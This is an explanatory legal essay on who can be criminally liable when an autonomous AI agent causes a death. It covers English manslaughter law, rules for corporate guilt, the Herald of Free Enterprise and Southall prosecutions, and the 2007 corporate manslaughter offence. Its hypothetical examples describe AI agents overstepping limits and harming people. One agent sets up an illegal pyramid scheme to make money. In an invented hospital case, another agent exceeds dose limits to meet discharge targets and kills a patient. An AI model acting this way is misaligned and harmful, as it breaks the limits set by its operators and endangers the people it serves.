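# Who can be criminally liable when an autonomous AI agent kills someone

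## What makes a person or a company guilty of a death

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions without a human approving each one. When an agent kills someone, only a person or a company can be criminally liable, because the law treats the agent as software. Liability depends on homicide law, which sets out what killings are crimes, and on the rules for when a company can commit an offence despite having no body to act with or mind to form an intention. Courts and legislatures developed most of the rules for companies after disasters on ferries and railways, in mines, and on gas and power networks, and prosecutors have only begun to try applying them to AI.

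Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an AI agent acts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a traveller the best train from Paris to London and then books the ticket. This difference affects how hard it is to prove what caused a harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) notes that causation is hard to prove in civil negligence claims when a system only recommends something, because somebody else has to follow the recommendation. It is much easier to prove when the system takes the action itself.

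Several people and companies could be held liable when an agent kills someone. The user gives the agent its goal. The developer is the company that builds it, and includes the engineers who design and test it and the managers and directors who decide to release it. The deployer is the company that uses the agent in its own business, and it has its own directors. The operator is the individual whose job is to run or watch the agent when the death happens. These roles can overlap, since a user may also be the operator and a developer may deploy its own product. For a self-driving car, Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability* lists the firm that designed it, the manufacturer, the programmer, the seller and any company that owns it. Krook adds "taskers", people whom an agent hires online to do physical jobs and who may not know what the job is for. The agent itself is also a candidate for liability.

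### Murder and manslaughter

To convict anyone of homicide, prosecutors must prove that the defendant did something, or failed to do something they had a duty to do. They must also prove that this caused the death and that the defendant had the kind of fault the offence requires. For most serious crimes, that fault is mens rea, a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. For one kind of manslaughter, it is gross negligence, which is carelessness so far below the proper standard that the law treats it as criminal, even if the defendant never thought about the danger.

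Intent separates murder from most manslaughter. In England and Wales, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Homicide* guidance, a sane person who unlawfully kills someone commits murder if they intended to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, which means really serious injury. Prosecutors do not have to prove a motive, or that the killer wished for the death. The killer's act must be a substantial cause of the death, but it need not be the only or main cause. Someone who kills without that intent is guilty of manslaughter at most. A killer who did have the intent is guilty of manslaughter rather than murder if one of three partial defences applies: loss of control, diminished responsibility or a suicide pact.

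A killing without intent can be manslaughter in two main ways. The first is by an unlawful and dangerous act, which means a deliberate crime, such as a punch, that any sober and reasonable person would realise must expose the victim to some harm. Engineers and hospital managers seldom commit such crimes at work. They more often do lawful things badly or fail to act, and an omission cannot support this form of the offence. The charge that matters most for them is the second form, gross negligence manslaughter.

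A user who sets an AI agent to kill someone raises no new problem of guilt. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, treat the robot as a tool, however intelligent it is. The person who programs it to do harm commits the crime through it and has the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. The law has long treated innocent human intermediaries the same way, under the doctrine of innocent agency. Krook retells the case of Saunders, who poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, and his wife was guilty of nothing because she did not know about the poison. Replacing the wife with an AI agent changes little, except that prosecutors may find written proof of the user's request in the agent's logs.

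Gross negligence manslaughter requires no intent, and a jury can convict a person who gave the danger no thought. This limits what writers on the subject call a "responsibility gap", where an AI agent does something criminal and nobody is liable. Krook gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. In Krook's analysis, the user is not liable because the user intended no crime, the developer is not liable because the developer did not foresee one, and the agent cannot have an intention. This analysis works for offences that require intent, but it proves less about a death.

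Gless and colleagues also reject the idea that an unpredictable machine excuses the people who release it. If a zoo manager lets a tiger out of its cage and it kills someone in the street, the manager cannot plead that nobody can control a wild animal, because a tiger's unpredictability is the reason to take care. But because robots bring large benefits, Gless and colleagues would punish only people who neglect reasonable measures to control the risk. Without that limit, the same reasoning would make developers and users answerable for every harm, since everyone who releases a self-teaching machine knows that it might do something unexpected. English law favours defendants more than the tiger example might suggest.

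### The Adomako test

The leading English case on gross negligence is *R v Adomako*, which the House of Lords decided in 1994. Adomako was an anaesthetist who failed to notice that his patient's breathing tube had come loose. Lord Mackay, giving the main judgment, told juries to take the questions in order: whether the defendant breached a duty of care under the ordinary principles of negligence, whether the breach caused the death, and whether it was bad enough to be a crime. Later judges made the test stricter and more exact. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* guidance sets out five elements from a 2017 Court of Appeal case, *R v Rose*, and the prosecution must prove all of them:

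1. The defendant owed the dead person a duty of care. Employers owe one to employees and clinicians to patients. Someone who helps to create a situation which they know, or ought to know, has become life-threatening will normally have a duty to take reasonable steps to save the person in danger.
2. The defendant breached that duty, by doing less than a competent person in the same role would have done. Inexperience is no answer here, though it can help the defendant at the fifth step.
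3. It was reasonably foreseeable that the breach would create a serious and obvious risk of death. A risk of injury, even of serious injury, is not enough.
4. The breach caused the death. It need not be the main cause, but it must have contributed significantly.
5. The breach was so exceptionally bad that it deserves criminal punishment and not merely an order to pay compensation.

Albion Chambers' *When Morality and the Law Divides* records that the Court of Appeal in *R v Broughton* (2020) counted six elements of gross negligence manslaughter rather than five, because it treated the existence of the risk of death and its foreseeability as separate elements. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

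Most of a prosecutor's difficulty in an AI case lies in the last three steps, one of which is foreseeability. Rose was an optometrist who had not properly examined the inside of a boy's eyes, where there were signs of the condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction. It held that a jury must judge the risk on what the defendant knew at the time of the breach, not on what the defendant would have learned by doing the job properly. An obvious risk is one that is already clear, "not one which might become apparent on further investigation". The judges were worried about doctors and opticians facing manslaughter charges over every missed routine test, but they left room to convict a defendant who fails to act on other clear warnings. The rule still protects people who did not look for a risk, including many people in companies that build or run complicated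 software.

Causation is hard to prove in a different way when the fault is an omission, because the jury has to be sure that proper care would have saved the victim. Broughton stayed with his girlfriend at a music festival while she was dying from a drug he had supplied, and did not get her medical help in time. An expert put her chance of survival with treatment at 90 per cent. 2 Hare Court (2020), a London barristers' chambers, explains that this was not enough, because it left a realistic possibility that she would have died anyway. A prosecutor who blamed a death on a missing human check or software test would likewise have to make the jury sure that the check or test would have prevented it.

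A free human choice can break the causal link between someone else's earlier fault and a death. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a drug, which the user then injected, had not committed unlawful act manslaughter, because the law treats informed adults of sound mind as autonomous. A developer or deployer might argue that an AI agent's decision also breaks the link, but *Kennedy* seems unlikely to help them because its reasoning depends on free will, which the law does not attribute to an AI agent.

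The fifth step, grossness, sets the highest standard. In *R v Misra* (2004) the Court of Appeal approved a trial judge's direction that mistakes, "even very serious mistakes", are nowhere near enough for manslaughter. Prosecutors look for evidence such as a series of serious breaches, warnings from colleagues that the defendant ignored, or a decision to override a system that was designed to be safe and had proved safe. They weigh this against the conditions in which the person was working. Because the offence is an individual one, the CPS tells prosecutors that they cannot add together the conduct of several medical staff to make up a gross breach that none of them committed alone.

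### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

If the humans may escape liability for lack of fault, one response is to prosecute the machine. The best-known case for doing so comes from the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy, whose *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) proposed three models. Under "perpetration via another", the agent is an innocent instrument and the programmer or user is the offender, as Saunders was with the apple. The "natural-probable-consequence" model makes programmers and users guilty of crimes that they did not plan but that were a natural and probable result of how they made or used the system. Kingston notes that American courts developed this idea for accomplices who already knew that some criminal scheme was under way, so it fits badly where the agent had a lawful purpose and the crime requires knowledge.

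In Hallevy's third model, "direct liability", the AI system is itself the offender. A crime consists of an external element and a fault element, and anything that satisfies both has committed it. A machine can do what an offence forbids, which satisfies the external element. Fault is harder to establish, but some offences, such as speeding, do not require it. On Hallevy's view, as Kingston reports it, the law might therefore convict the program that was driving a speeding car. The precedent is companies, which are artificial entities that courts already convict. Hallevy (2015), in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, grants that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines and calls the result "odd and weird", but maintains that it is inevitable unless legislators change the basic definitions of criminal law. Hallevy (2019), in *The Basic Models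 of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, repeats that all three models work within the current definitions.

Weigend, a German criminal lawyer, replies that punishing robots is at present neither conceptually coherent nor feasible, and most directly attacks the comparison with companies. A company makes free decisions through its board and other legal organs. A fine can deter its managers, and the company can compensate victims and reform the way it works. None of this is true of a robot. Engineers can retrain it, but that repairs the robot rather than punishing it. Retributive punishment makes sense only if whoever receives it can feel punished and connect the punishment with an earlier wrong. Gless and colleagues had earlier argued that, in practice, the robot's owner would pay any fine, and that destroying the robot would look like an execution to a human observer but have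 no comparable effect on the robot.

Part of this reply is out of date. Gless and colleagues were describing the machines of 2016, which they thought could not reflect on whether an action was good or bad, and language models can now discuss that at length. The point about punishment holds up better, because a system's fluent talk about blame is not evidence that it suffers from being blamed. Weigend accepts that later machines might have the sensitivity to moral blame that present ones lack, and also describes rival theories in which culpability is a status that society confers rather than a fact about anyone's free will. Under such a theory, robots could become guilty once people treated them as equals who ought to obey the law.

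Hallevy's claim of inevitability also fails because English law defines murder as a killing by "a person", and an AI system is not a person in law. Companies are legal persons because the law made them so, and a legislature could do the same for AI agents. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, considered this idea in its July 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. According to MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025), the paper found that current systems are not complex enough to warrant legal personality. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* adds that the Commission expected the option to become more relevant as the technology advances, and saw a need for some way to sanction a system that committed an offence. Until a legislature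 acts, a prosecutor can charge only the humans and companies around the agent.

### An invented case: the overnight dose

Suppose that a hospital company runs a developer's agent that sets drug doses overnight. Four people have a part in what follows:

- (a) A developer's engineer has logged that the agent sometimes exceeds dose limits to meet discharge targets.
- (b) The developer's product manager released it without reading the log.
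- (c) A hospital technician switched off an independent dose alarm because of false alerts.
- (d) The hospital's operations director approved running it with no nurse checking, knowing neither (a) nor (c).

The agent gives a patient a fatal dose.

Nobody meant to kill or seriously injure the patient, so nobody is guilty of murder. Only the engineer knew what the agent did, and anyone who knows that a system exceeds the limits on dangerous drugs can probably foresee a death. But the engineer logged the fault, so a prosecutor would have to show that a competent engineer would have done much more, and that only logging it was exceptionally bad.

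The product manager seems more blameworthy but may be less likely to be convicted. Releasing a medical system without reading its fault log is clearly careless, but under *Rose*, the jury cannot treat the manager as having known what the log would have revealed. Unless other clear warnings had reached the manager, the risk of death may therefore not have been obvious in the legal sense.

The prosecution can show that the technician deliberately switched off a safety device. The technician can answer that the alarm kept going off for no reason, so it is hard to call it a system that had proved to be safe. It is also uncertain whether switching off the alarm caused the death. The jury would need to be sure that, with the alarm on, someone would have heard it and stopped or reversed the dose in time, in a hospital where no nurse was checking.

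The last of the four is the operations director, who removed the human check. That decision had the widest effect, but the director made it without knowing about the fault or that the alarm wasn't working. A jury would have to decide whether a prudent director who knew only what this one knew would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death. It might find that they would have, if the drugs were dangerous enough and the agent new enough. On these facts alone, a conviction is far from certain for any of the four. Prosecutors cannot combine the four people's faults in a case against one of them, so the next possibility is to charge one of the companies.

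### The rules for companies

An attribution rule determines whose acts or thoughts count as a company's own. The oldest English attribution rule for serious crime is the *identification doctrine*, under which a company is guilty only if a senior person who embodies it is personally guilty. Lawyers call that person the company's "directing mind and will". *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes the doctrine as the restrictive rule that prevailed through the twentieth century.

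Under the wider *senior manager rule*, a company commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the rule has applied to every kind of offence across the United Kingdom since 29 June 2026, while an earlier version covered only economic crimes.

Under the American federal doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a company is criminally liable for crimes that employees of any rank commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Gless and colleagues note, however, that several states require a high managerial agent to be involved.

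All three of these rules require one guilty person. *Aggregation* instead makes the company guilty by adding together the faults or knowledge of several people. Where a court allows it, a company can be grossly negligent even though each employee was only somewhat careless.

*Collective knowledge* is the American form of aggregation, under which a company counts as knowing everything its employees know. If one employee knows that a part is defective and another knows where it is used, the company counts as knowing both facts, even if the two employees have never spoken.

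The remaining two are offences in their own right, and both focus on the organisation. An *organisational-failure offence* makes an organisation liable for how it was run, without requiring one guilty individual. Gless and colleagues describe a Swiss version, under which a company faces a fine of up to five million francs if someone commits a crime within its business and its poor organisation makes it impossible to tell who.

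A company commits a *failure-to-prevent offence* when a specified wrong occurs, unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions. Britain has such an offence for fraud. The law firm McDermott notes that a company has a full defence if it can prove it had reasonable fraud prevention procedures at the time.

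## The Herald of Free Enterprise ferry and the Southall train

On 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. The sea flooded in and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's accident record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193. Prosecutors charged the ferry company with manslaughter, and in the late 1990s they brought the same charge against a train operator after a crash at Southall, in west London. Both manslaughter cases failed because of the identification doctrine, under which a company is guilty only if a senior person who embodies it is personally guilty.

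### The open doors

Assistant bosun Mark Stanley, whose job was to close the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin when the ship sailed. The chief officer reported nothing to the captain, David Lewry, who left port without confirming that the ship was ready for sea. According to *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, an account by the marine insurer UK P&I Club, Lewry explained that he was using the same system as every earlier captain of the ferry and that the company's senior captain had approved it. The company's standing orders did not mention opening or closing the doors.

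The company's ferries had left port with their bow or stern doors open at least five times before. Management heard about some of these incidents, but nobody told the captains of the other ferries.

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the three-month inquiry, blamed Lewry, Stanley and the first officer, Leslie Sabel. He was at least as hard on the ship's owners, who traded as Townsend Thoresen. *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he accused them of "staggering complacency". The paper's fuller report, *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’*, quotes his finding that a "disease of sloppiness" affected the management from top to bottom. The inquiry also found that no one person at the company was responsible for safety.

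Sheen was investigating why the ship capsized, so he could criticise "management" as a body without deciding which manager had done what. To convict the company of manslaughter, however, a prosecutor had to answer that question.

### The trial of the ferry company

An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases. In June 1989 the Director of Public Prosecutions charged seven individuals and the company, by then called P&O European Ferries. *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a Law Commission report proposing new homicide offences, describes the history of the case.

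P&O first asked the trial judge, Mr Justice Turner, to throw out the charges against it. According to an extract from the ruling in *P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd*, the company argued that manslaughter means the killing of one natural person by another. A company is not a natural person, and P&O said it was no accident that there was no record of an English court convicting a company of manslaughter. P&O accepted that a court could attribute a criminal state of mind to a company. The prosecution replied that no statute fully defined murder or manslaughter, so there was no reason in principle to exempt companies.

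Turner ruled for the prosecution. He held that if a person who embodies a company, and is acting for its purposes, causes a death by something they do or fail to do, the company may be guilty of manslaughter as well as the person (quoted in Douglas 2008, *Master or Servant*). The ruling made it possible to try a company for manslaughter, but it also made the company's guilt depend on the guilt of a particular person, and P&O would escape conviction because of that condition.

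The trial collapsed after 27 days at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Turner told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, including Lewry. The prosecution then dropped its case against the chief officer and the assistant bosun, and the jury acquitted them too. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* attributes the collapse to the prosecution's allegation that there was an obvious risk the ferry would sail with its doors open, capsize and kill people. Turner said that the risk "was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them". Lewry's lawyer said that the same procedures had proved safe on 60,000 Channel crossings.

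Douglas instead attributes the collapse mainly to P&O having no director responsible for safety and no clear safety rules, above all on sailing with open doors. The Law Commission gives a third explanation, that the case against the company had to fail once there was too little evidence against anyone who could be identified with it. These explanations are compatible. Some managers had heard about earlier open-door sailings but the captains had not, and nobody was responsible for collecting the reports and acting on them. A safety director might have received all the reports, and the danger might then have been obvious to someone senior enough to be identified with the company. Failing to appoint one was among the worst things P&O had done, and it also helped the company avoid conviction.

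The *Herald* case was tried before *Adomako*, when this kind of manslaughter depended on recklessness, so a judge would direct a jury differently today. The new direction would probably not make the prosecution's task much easier, because the risk must still be obvious and, under *Rose*, the jury can consider only what the defendant knew.

### The directing mind

The leading statement of the identification doctrine is in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, reported in 1972. Tesco was prosecuted because a shop had advertised a special offer on washing powder when it had only full-price packs on sale. The House of Lords held that the shop manager's conduct was not Tesco's conduct. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), a paper by the London barristers at Red Lion Chambers, calls this the first definitive statement of the doctrine, though judges had been referring to a company's "directing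 mind and will" since a shipping case in 1915.

Lord Reid explained the idea in *Tesco* by comparing a company with a living person. A person has a mind that can know, intend or be negligent, and hands to carry out its decisions. A company has neither, so it has to act through people. Most of them are its servants or agents, and their acts are not the company's own for the purposes of serious crime. But when one of the few people at the top acts within their proper sphere, they are acting *as* the company, and any guilty mind they have is the company's.

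The courts had a reason to limit the doctrine to a company's most senior people. If a company were guilty whenever an employee committed a crime at work, a court might convict a business whose directors had done everything they could to prevent the crime, and the law would treat careful and careless companies alike. The standard example is a shop manager who ignores head office's instructions, and the doctrine gives a fair result there.

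The identification doctrine works badly when the fault lies in how senior management has organised the company. The Law Commission reported that the more diffuse a company's structure is, and the more power it gives to semi-independent managers, the more easily it can avoid liability. Critics cited by the Commission thought this gave unscrupulous managers a motive to decentralise safety. They pointed to companies that sent their safety research to outside laboratories, which competed on price, and could then blame the laboratories for any weak checks. An AI developer that bought its safety testing from another firm could similarly blame that firm.

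The pattern of convictions fits this criticism. By 1996 English prosecutors had brought only four manslaughter cases against companies and had won one, against OLL Ltd, which ran an activity centre. The case followed the deaths of four teenagers on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. Peter Kite, the managing director, ran OLL himself, and the Law Commission called it a "one-man company". Kite was clearly its directing mind, so when the jury at Winchester Crown Court found him guilty in December 1994, the company was guilty too.

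Jackson Transport (Ossett) Ltd became the second company convicted a few years later. Brightmine's *Penalising corporate killers* notes that it was also a small or medium-sized firm with one clear person in charge. Over the same period, large organisations were severely criticised after disasters but not convicted of manslaughter. Thirty-one people died in a fire at King's Cross underground station in 1987, 167 on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, and 35 in the Clapham rail crash later that year. The King's Cross inquiry criticised London Underground partly because, as at the ferry company, no one person had overall responsibility. The Clapham inquiry listed 16 serious errors and found that they went "much wider and higher in the organisation" than the staff working that day.

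Haigh (2012), in *An analysis of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act (2007)*, concludes that under the identification doctrine it was in practice impossible to convict a large company of manslaughter, but fairly simple to convict a one-man firm. Two convictions and a handful of prosecutions are a small sample, and the doctrine was not the only obstacle. Some writers cited by the Law Commission also thought that prosecutors did not examine deaths at work closely because they did not see corporate crime as real crime. But P&O's trial is good evidence for Haigh's view, because prosecutors did bring that case, after an inquiry had condemned the company's whole management, and still lost it before the defence had to answer.

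### Southall

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London Paddington collided with a freight train that was crossing its track at Southall. The collision killed seven passengers and injured 151 people. The Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000) sets out the facts.

The passenger train had two safety systems designed to stop it from passing a red signal even if the driver made a mistake. One, the Automatic Warning System, had been common on British trains since the 1950s, but somebody had deliberately switched it off. The other, Automatic Train Protection, was also off. The train company was testing it for the track owner, Railtrack, and was the only British operator using it. The driver was experienced and knew neither system was working, but he had no second qualified person with him in the cab.

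The signals worked properly, showing green, double yellow, single yellow and then red. The driver remembered passing the green signal, and the next one he recalled seeing was the red. He braked as hard as he could, but it was too late. He had covered the previous 3,600 metres in little more than a minute, at an average of 116 miles per hour.

Prosecutors charged the operator, Great Western Trains, with seven counts of manslaughter. They accepted that the driver had missed two warning signals, but argued that the company should never have let a train run with both systems off and only one man in the cab. At the start of the trial, in June 1999, Mr Justice Scott Baker ruled that gross negligence manslaughter requires proof of a guilty mind, and that a company can be guilty only through the guilt of a human being with whom the law identifies it. The manslaughter case ended there, because prosecutors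 had charged no employee except the driver, and a driver is not the directing mind of a train company.

The company then pleaded guilty to an offence under the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, and the judge fined it £1.5 million. The Act requires employers to run their businesses without exposing the public to health and safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty falls on the employer itself, so the prosecution does not have to prove that a director was guilty. In an earlier case against British Steel, Lord Justice Steyn had said that a directing-mind requirement would "drive a juggernaut through the legislative scheme".

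Scott Baker called the company's offence "a serious fault of senior management" when he fined it. He had already ended the manslaughter case because the prosecution could not point to a guilty senior person who could be identified with the company. Both conclusions were correct under the law as he understood it, because a court can find that a group of managers ran something badly without finding that any one of them committed manslaughter.

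### Why the Court of Appeal required a guilty individual

After an acquittal, the Attorney General can ask the Court of Appeal to settle a point of law for future cases. The Attorney General referred both of Scott Baker's rulings, and in February 2000 the court held that he had been wrong to require proof of a guilty mind for gross negligence manslaughter. It agreed with him that a company could be convicted of that crime only if a person who could be identified with the company was guilty of it.

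The court followed *Adomako* on the guilty mind. That test is objective, so prosecutors need no evidence of what the defendant was thinking, but they may still want it. A jury will more readily find negligence gross if it hears that the defendant saw the danger and carried on, or was indifferent to an obvious one.

This conclusion gave the prosecution its best argument on the other point. The courts had invented the directing mind so that a company could have a state of mind. If the crime does not require a state of mind, it is hard to see why the prosecution should have to identify a directing mind. Richard Lissack, the Attorney General's barrister, proposed "personal liability" instead. He argued that a train company has its own duty to its passengers to operate a safe system. If it breaches that duty badly enough and people die, the company has committed manslaughter, and the prosecution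 does not need to identify a director who breached it. Lissack added that a large company should be as exposed to prosecution as a one-man company.

Lissack relied on several cases in which the courts had already relaxed the doctrine. The most important was *Meridian*, a 1995 Privy Council decision. Two investment managers had bought shares for their company without the board's knowledge and without giving a notice the law required. The Privy Council treated the managers' knowledge as the company's. Lord Hoffmann explained that where the ordinary rules of attribution would defeat a law's purpose, a court should ask whose act or knowledge was meant to count as the company's under that law. The disclosure law was meant to make buyers identify themselves quickly, so the knowledge that counted was that of the managers who bought the shares. Lissack asked the court to apply the same method to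 manslaughter.

The Court of Appeal refused. It said the doctrine is as relevant to a company's acts as to its state of mind. A company cannot drive a train or decide to run one without a human being, so even a crime of pure negligence leaves open whose conduct counts. The court read *Meridian* and the health and safety cases as interpretations of particular statutes, whereas manslaughter was a common law offence, developed by judges. It also noted that nobody in *Adomako* had mentioned companies. Finally, the Law Commission had drafted a bill in 1996 to make companies liable for deaths caused by management failure. The bill would have been unnecessary if, as Lissack argued, existing law already did that.

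Only the point about acts directly addresses Lissack's argument, and it is open to doubt. The complaint against Great Western was about an omission, its lack of a safe system for running trains whose protection was off. In a commentary on the British Steel case, the criminal lawyer Sir John Smith had argued that when the law puts a duty on an employer and nobody performs it, the employer has personally failed, and there is no need to find an individual whose act counts as the employer's. Smith was writing about a statutory duty, but a company's duty to its passengers seems to work the same way. The stronger ground for the decision is that the change was too large for judges to make. The court said that even if it had been in doubt, it would have left the policy to Parliament, which had had the Law Commission's draft bill for almost four years.

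Lissack had two fallback arguments. He suggested that the jury could infer that some senior employee must be guilty, even if nobody could say who. The court found no support for that in the authorities. He also argued for aggregation, meaning that a series of minor management failures could together amount to gross negligence by the company. A leading textbook had tentatively supported the idea, by analogy with civil claims. But in *Spooner*, a case arising from the *Herald* inquest, Lord Justice Bingham had said that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another. The Law Commission also opposed aggregation. The Court of Appeal dealt with it in one sentence: "We reject the suggestion that aggregation has any proper role to play."

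That refusal has a fair reason behind it. If five people each make an ordinary mistake, none of them deserves a manslaughter conviction, and adding the mistakes together does not make any of them worse. But at Southall the danger came from running the train with both warning systems off and no second person watching the signals. Any one of these safeguards would have reduced the danger, and the company was better placed than any single employee to see that all of them were missing. Some American courts do add together what different employees know, as in the later prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric.

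### The senior manager rule

Parliament replaced this law for deaths with the corporate manslaughter offence of 2007. The identification doctrine still applied to most other serious crimes, and a failed fraud prosecution against Barclays in 2018 persuaded many people that it had become too narrow. Barclays' chief executive and group finance director were among those accused over the terms on which the bank had raised money from Qatari investors. The High Court held that neither was the bank's directing mind for that purpose, because authority for the deal lay with the board and its committees.

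In 2022 the Law Commission published an options paper on reform. According to Red Lion Chambers, its main concerns were that the doctrine was easier to apply to small companies than to large ones, had hard-to-predict results, and favoured companies with complicated structures and uninvolved boards. Although the result in *Barclays* had surprised people, the Commission thought it was consistent with *Tesco*.

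Parliament responded with the senior manager rule. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 applied it to economic offences such as fraud and bribery from 26 December 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced it from 29 June 2026 with the current version, which covers every offence. The older identification doctrine survives, as Travers Smith notes in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), so prosecutors can choose between the doctrine and the senior manager rule.

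A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. The test is what the person does, so a job title or a seat on the board does not settle it. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that regional managers, heads of divisions, senior project managers and senior finance or personnel staff could all qualify. The executives in *Barclays* plainly would, and a manager in charge of a whole region of Tesco shops might, but the Tesco shop manager probably still would not, since one shop is hardly a substantial part of a national chain.

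The offence must also fall within the manager's actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the company has given the manager, and apparent authority is what an outsider would reasonably think the manager has. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company authorised the crime. Reed Smith (2026) explains that the act only has to be of a type that the manager was allowed to do, or that someone in that position would ordinarily do. A finance chief who lies about the company's accounts meets this test, because making statements about the accounts is part of the job. The limits are less clear for personal offences. Witnesses told Parliament that a company might be liable for a manager's dangerous driving between meetings. For a death caused by an AI agent, authority should rarely be hard to prove, because approving a release or deciding how closely staff will supervise a system is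 normal management work.

The rule is strict on companies in other ways. Slaughter and May points out that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions, and that prosecutors need not show that the manager meant to benefit the company, which they would have to show in the United States. However, a company can avoid liability if all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and would not have been an offence if the company had done it itself. An AI developer whose managers did everything abroad could try to use that exception, but a foreign company running a British hospital through managers in Britain could not.

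All of this increases the number of people whose crimes can make a company guilty, but as Reed Smith notes, prosecutors must still prove the whole offence against one of them, including any mens rea. Alford, Fathers and Warke (2026), in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, contrast the senior manager rule, which requires the manager to commit the crime personally, with the corporate manslaughter offence of 2007, which uses almost the same definition of senior management but depends on how senior managers ran the organisation.

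P&O was acquitted in the ferry case because Turner found too little evidence against any of the five most senior individuals on trial. Some of them had been senior officials of the company, so the new rule, which lets the prosecution rely on a wider range of managers, would have added nothing. Its effect in the Southall case is less certain because no manager stood trial. If an investigation had shown that one senior operations manager knew both warning systems were off and still sent the train out with one man in the cab, the new rule could have attributed that manager's guilt to the company. It would not have helped if the decisions had been spread across several departments.

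It is also unclear whether the new rule applies to gross negligence manslaughter. Travers Smith, Reed Smith, Kingsley Napley in *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) and Chambers and Partners in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) all say that it could, and some present this as the clearest example of the rule's effect. None of them discusses section 20 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, which abolished gross negligence manslaughter "in its application to corporations". The 2026 Act's list of repeals does not include section 20. The CPS still tells prosecutors in its *Corporate Manslaughter* guidance that the offence does not apply to companies.

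A prosecutor could answer that section 250 is the later law, covers any offence a senior manager commits, and makes no exception for manslaughter. A company would reply that Parliament created a separate scheme for deaths in 2007 and was unlikely to undo part of it without saying so. The company's argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the point. Section 20 does not mention unlawful act manslaughter, and according to the government's explanatory notes to the 2007 Act, it does not affect culpable homicide, the Scottish equivalent of manslaughter. The senior manager rule could therefore apply to those offences even if the company is right about gross negligence manslaughter.

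Courts have had little chance to resolve these questions. In May 2026 Slaughter and May reported that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version of the rule. Lawyers at a Red Lion Chambers discussion in July did not expect a significant wave of prosecutions under the new one. They also thought safety regulators might keep to the offences they already use, which do not require them to prove who counts as a senior manager.

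### The overnight dose under both rules

In the invented hospital case, the identification doctrine is unlikely to make either company guilty. The developer's engineer and product manager and the hospital's technician are too junior to embody a company. The operations director might embody the hospital company, but after *Barclays* only if the board had given the director full authority to decide how the agent would run. The senior manager rule makes it easier to attribute a manager's crime to the company. The director almost certainly counts as a senior manager, the product manager may do so if the agent is a substantial part of the developer's business, and both made their decisions as part of their normal work. But neither company is guilty unless its manager personally committed manslaughter, which is doubtful here because the product manager had not read the log and the director did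 not know about the fault or the alarm. English law rejects aggregation, so the prosecution cannot add the engineer's knowledge to the product manager's decision, or the technician's act to the director's. Even if one of the managers were guilty, section 20 might still protect the company. As with the Southall train, a safety device was switched off and nobody was there to notice, and the most likely conviction is again for a health and safety offence.

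## Britain's corporate manslaughter offence of 2007

After the *Herald* and Southall prosecutions failed, Parliament created a homicide offence that only organisations can commit. It came into force on 6 April 2008 and is called corporate manslaughter in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and corporate homicide in Scotland. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. According to the government's notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, liability no longer depends on the guilt of any individual. Prosecutors must still prove that senior management was partly at fault, and critics blame that requirement for the small number of prosecutions.

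### The elements of the offence

Only certain organisations can commit the offence. They include companies, police forces, dozens of government bodies, and any partnership, trade union or employers' association that employs people. NHS trusts and councils are also covered because they are incorporated by statute. Individuals cannot commit the offence or, as the CPS points out, be guilty of assisting or encouraging it. Nearly every business that builds or runs AI agents would be covered, but a lone programmer or an informal group of volunteers who publish an agent together would not.

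The organisation must also have owed the dead person a "relevant duty of care". Employers owe one to their workers, and occupiers owe one to people on their premises. The Act also lists duties that arise from supplying goods or services, other commercial activities, and using a vehicle or piece of equipment. Each duty must already exist in the civil law of negligence. The judge decides whether there was a duty, whereas in an individual's manslaughter trial the jury decides whether the facts establish one.

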